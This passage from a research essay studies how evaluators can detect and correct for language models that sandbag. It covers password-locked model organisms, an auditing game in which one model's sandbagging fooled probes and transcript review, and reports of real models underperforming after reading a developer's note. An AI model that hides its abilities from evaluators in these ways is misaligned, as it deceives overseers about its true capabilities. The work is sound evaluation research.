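Training also raised some honest scores. One honest model gained 10 points on GPQA science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. If an evaluator subtracted a typical honest gain of 10 points from Oak's 35, the remaining 25 would still be almost twice the true gap.

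Training on a different task worked only if the model also sandbagged on that task. Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, gained 17 points on the cybersecurity challenges after one science demonstration. Oak sandbagged only on those challenges, and training it on other tasks had almost no effect there. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations in one subject unlocked others, but their models were also locked in the subjects the demonstrations came from. An evaluator who suspects that a model sandbags only on tests of dangerous knowledge therefore can't rely on harmless demonstrations to reveal that knowledge.

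The blue team also trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether it was playing an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar higher deception scores than the small reference model on many tasks. But they also reacted to harmless habits that the red team had trained into some models, such as overusing double negatives, and they failed to detect Oak's sandbagging. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on the warning about Cedar, which was correct.

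Cedar's answers resembled those of a weaker model, and neither prompting nor inspecting transcripts revealed its underperformance. If it also got the same items right as a weaker model would, person-fit statistics will miss the underperformance too, and a correction that acts only on surprising patterns will leave the low estimate in place. The evaluator should record this as a failure of the correction, since the lack of a warning is not evidence of the model's true ability.

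### Simulating the shifts first

The auditing game tested human judgement and elicitation methods. A psychometric correction needs only marks, so an evaluator can try it on thousands of simulated tests before training any models. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), which compares simple averages with IRT, argues that only simulated data allow a definitive comparison, because researchers don't otherwise know the true ranking. In each simulation, the evaluator chooses the abilities, difficulties and shifts, generates the answers, and applies the correction without using the true values.

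The table gives the estimates that three methods would approach with many repeated runs. The model has θ = 1, every item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and each suppressed item has a shift of 2 logits. The majority rule bases its estimate on the largest group of items with mutually consistent results, as robust scaling does.

| Items suppressed | No correction | Majority rule | Suppressed items dropped |
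|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 0 | 1 or −1 | 1 |
| Three-quarters | −0.47 | −1 | 1 |
| All | −1 | −1 | No items left |

If the evaluator simulated only the case with a quarter of the items suppressed, the majority rule would seem perfect, but with three-quarters suppressed, it increases the error from 1.47 to 2 logits. The last column assumes that the evaluator knows exactly which items are faulty, so the simulation should also include cases where some items are mislabeled.

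A simulation should also include calibration errors. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, checked a calibration with about 12 test-takers on synthetic data. The estimated difficulties correlated with the true order at about 0.93, but the estimated discriminations did so at only about 0.60. A correction that uses the true discriminations would therefore do better in a simulation than in practice, where they must be estimated.

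### What to measure

The study should report both the bias and the typical error, because a correction can reduce the first and increase the second.

Interval coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contain the true ability. In the 20-item test with ten items suppressed by 2 logits, coverage is only about 40% without correction. Dropping the suppressed items raises it to between 93% and 97%, depending on how the evaluator treats a perfect score, which gives an infinite ability estimate. Takayama and Shimizu similarly tested whether their IRT method's stated uncertainty matched the actual variation in simulations with 25 to 1,000 items.

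The evaluator also needs the rate of false upward corrections, which is how often the method raises the estimate of a model that already performs at its full ability. Suppose half of a 200-item test is numerical, and a rule drops the numerical items whenever the model does significantly worse on them in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A model that performs at its full ability and is equally good at both halves triggers the rule 5% of the time. When it does, its estimate rises by about 0.3 logits on average.

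An honest model whose arithmetic really is one logit weaker than its other skills would trigger the rule about 96% of the time. If its ability on the other items is 1, its estimate would rise from about 0.5 to about 1. Changing the threshold would not help, because a parser fault could produce the same answers. A validation study using only evenly skilled honest models would miss this problem.

### Moving to model organisms

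Simulated answers follow the IRT formula exactly, but real models have their own strengths and weaknesses on individual items. After the simulations, the evaluator should therefore test the correction on locked models, some suppressed on a quarter of the items, some on three-quarters and some on all of them. Some of the partially suppressed models should be suppressed on easy items and others on hard ones, because a method that detects suppression on easy items may miss it on hard ones.

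Each model takes the test with and without its password. The answers given with the password establish the ability that the correction should recover from the answers given without it. The evaluator who applies the correction should not know the password or which models are locked, and should choose the correction rule before seeing any results. Niyigaba and colleagues similarly avoided using the password when they chose which attention heads to switch off in their locked models.

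The target, the unlocked model's measured ability, is also an estimate. If it has a standard error of 0.2 logits and the correction has a typical error of 0.5, the corrected estimate will typically differ from the target by about 0.54. Running the unlocked model on more items reduces the error in the target. It would not reveal whether the unlocked score is itself too low, so the evaluator should also try better prompts and larger token budgets with the password in place.

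The study needs controls that are actually weak and score about as low as the locked models, including the weaker model that each locked model imitates. If the correction raises the scores of a locked model and its weak control by the same amount, it has not detected suppression. Some controls should have uneven skills. Others should get the same amount of training as the locked models but no lock, to show whether the training itself affects the correction.

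Simulations are better than locked models for measuring coverage, because with 1,000 simulated tests, a 95% coverage rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. With ten locked models, the true coverage could be as low as 69% even if every interval contains the target. If a method makes no false corrections on 20 honest models, its true false correction rate could still be as high as 17%. Both calculations assume that the models are independent, but the two sandbaggers in the auditing game came from the same original model.

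No published study appears to have tested a psychometric correction for language models in this way. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* comes closest. It flagged models prompted to behave differently during an evaluation, but did not calculate their corrected abilities. Gan and colleagues removed an estimated shift from a suppressed model's answer scores and recovered 52% to 59% of the lost accuracy on new questions, but they needed the unsuppressed model to estimate the shift. The best evidence for this type of correction therefore still comes from Wise and Kuhfeld's retest study of students.

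### How well organisms represent real cases

A correction that works on locked models may not work on a model that underperforms for another reason. For accidental faults, an evaluator often doesn't need a lock, because the retest design also works on an ordinary model with a token cap or a faulty parser. This reproduces the fault itself rather than only a low score, as a lock does.

The harder accidental cases are those where nobody knows which prompt or method would bring out the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their results are weaker evidence about these cases than about intentional sandbagging. Their locked models had been trained to give good answers when given the password, so good answers may have been unusually easy to recover. A skill that a model has never been trained to display could take many more demonstrations to elicit.

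The researchers tested part of this concern with a toy task in which small models applied a sequence of functions to four numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. All eventually unlocked, but they had only 18 million parameters, so the ratio may differ for large models.

Model organisms are easy to make by prompting, and the model's score under an honest prompt provides the target for the correction. But an instruction to do badly can produce crude behaviour, such as the preference for certain answer positions reported in *Below-Chance Blindness*. A correction tuned on such models might detect position bias well but fail on other kinds of suppression.

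Training a model to underperform can produce more convincing failures, but it also builds in the decision to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that a model which sandbags for its own reasons might have to work out when and how to do it, and an evaluator could find signs of this in its written reasoning. Such a model could also be harder to correct, because it might cooperate on tasks that look like training and continue to underperform elsewhere. The researchers therefore advise caution about their own success with a single demonstration.

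In the closest available experiment to self-initiated sandbagging, a developer's note led Mistral Large to underperform at mathematics without any instruction to do so. Tice and colleagues adapted the set-up from one that had led Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 to sandbag. A model that underperforms in response to what it reads is more realistic than a password-locked model. The score that a correction should recover is also easy to obtain, because the researchers can remove the note and test the model again.

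This check is impossible for a model whose reasons for underperforming are unknown, because there is no note to remove and no password to supply. The evaluator has to assume that the correction works as well on this model as it did on the model organisms. Reporting the error separately for prompted, trained and self-initiated underperformance shows how much the error varies with the cause, and so how risky that assumption is. If a correction has a typical error of 0.3 logits on prompted models and 1.5 on trained ones, an average of 0.9 describes neither group, and a safety evaluator should plan for the larger error.
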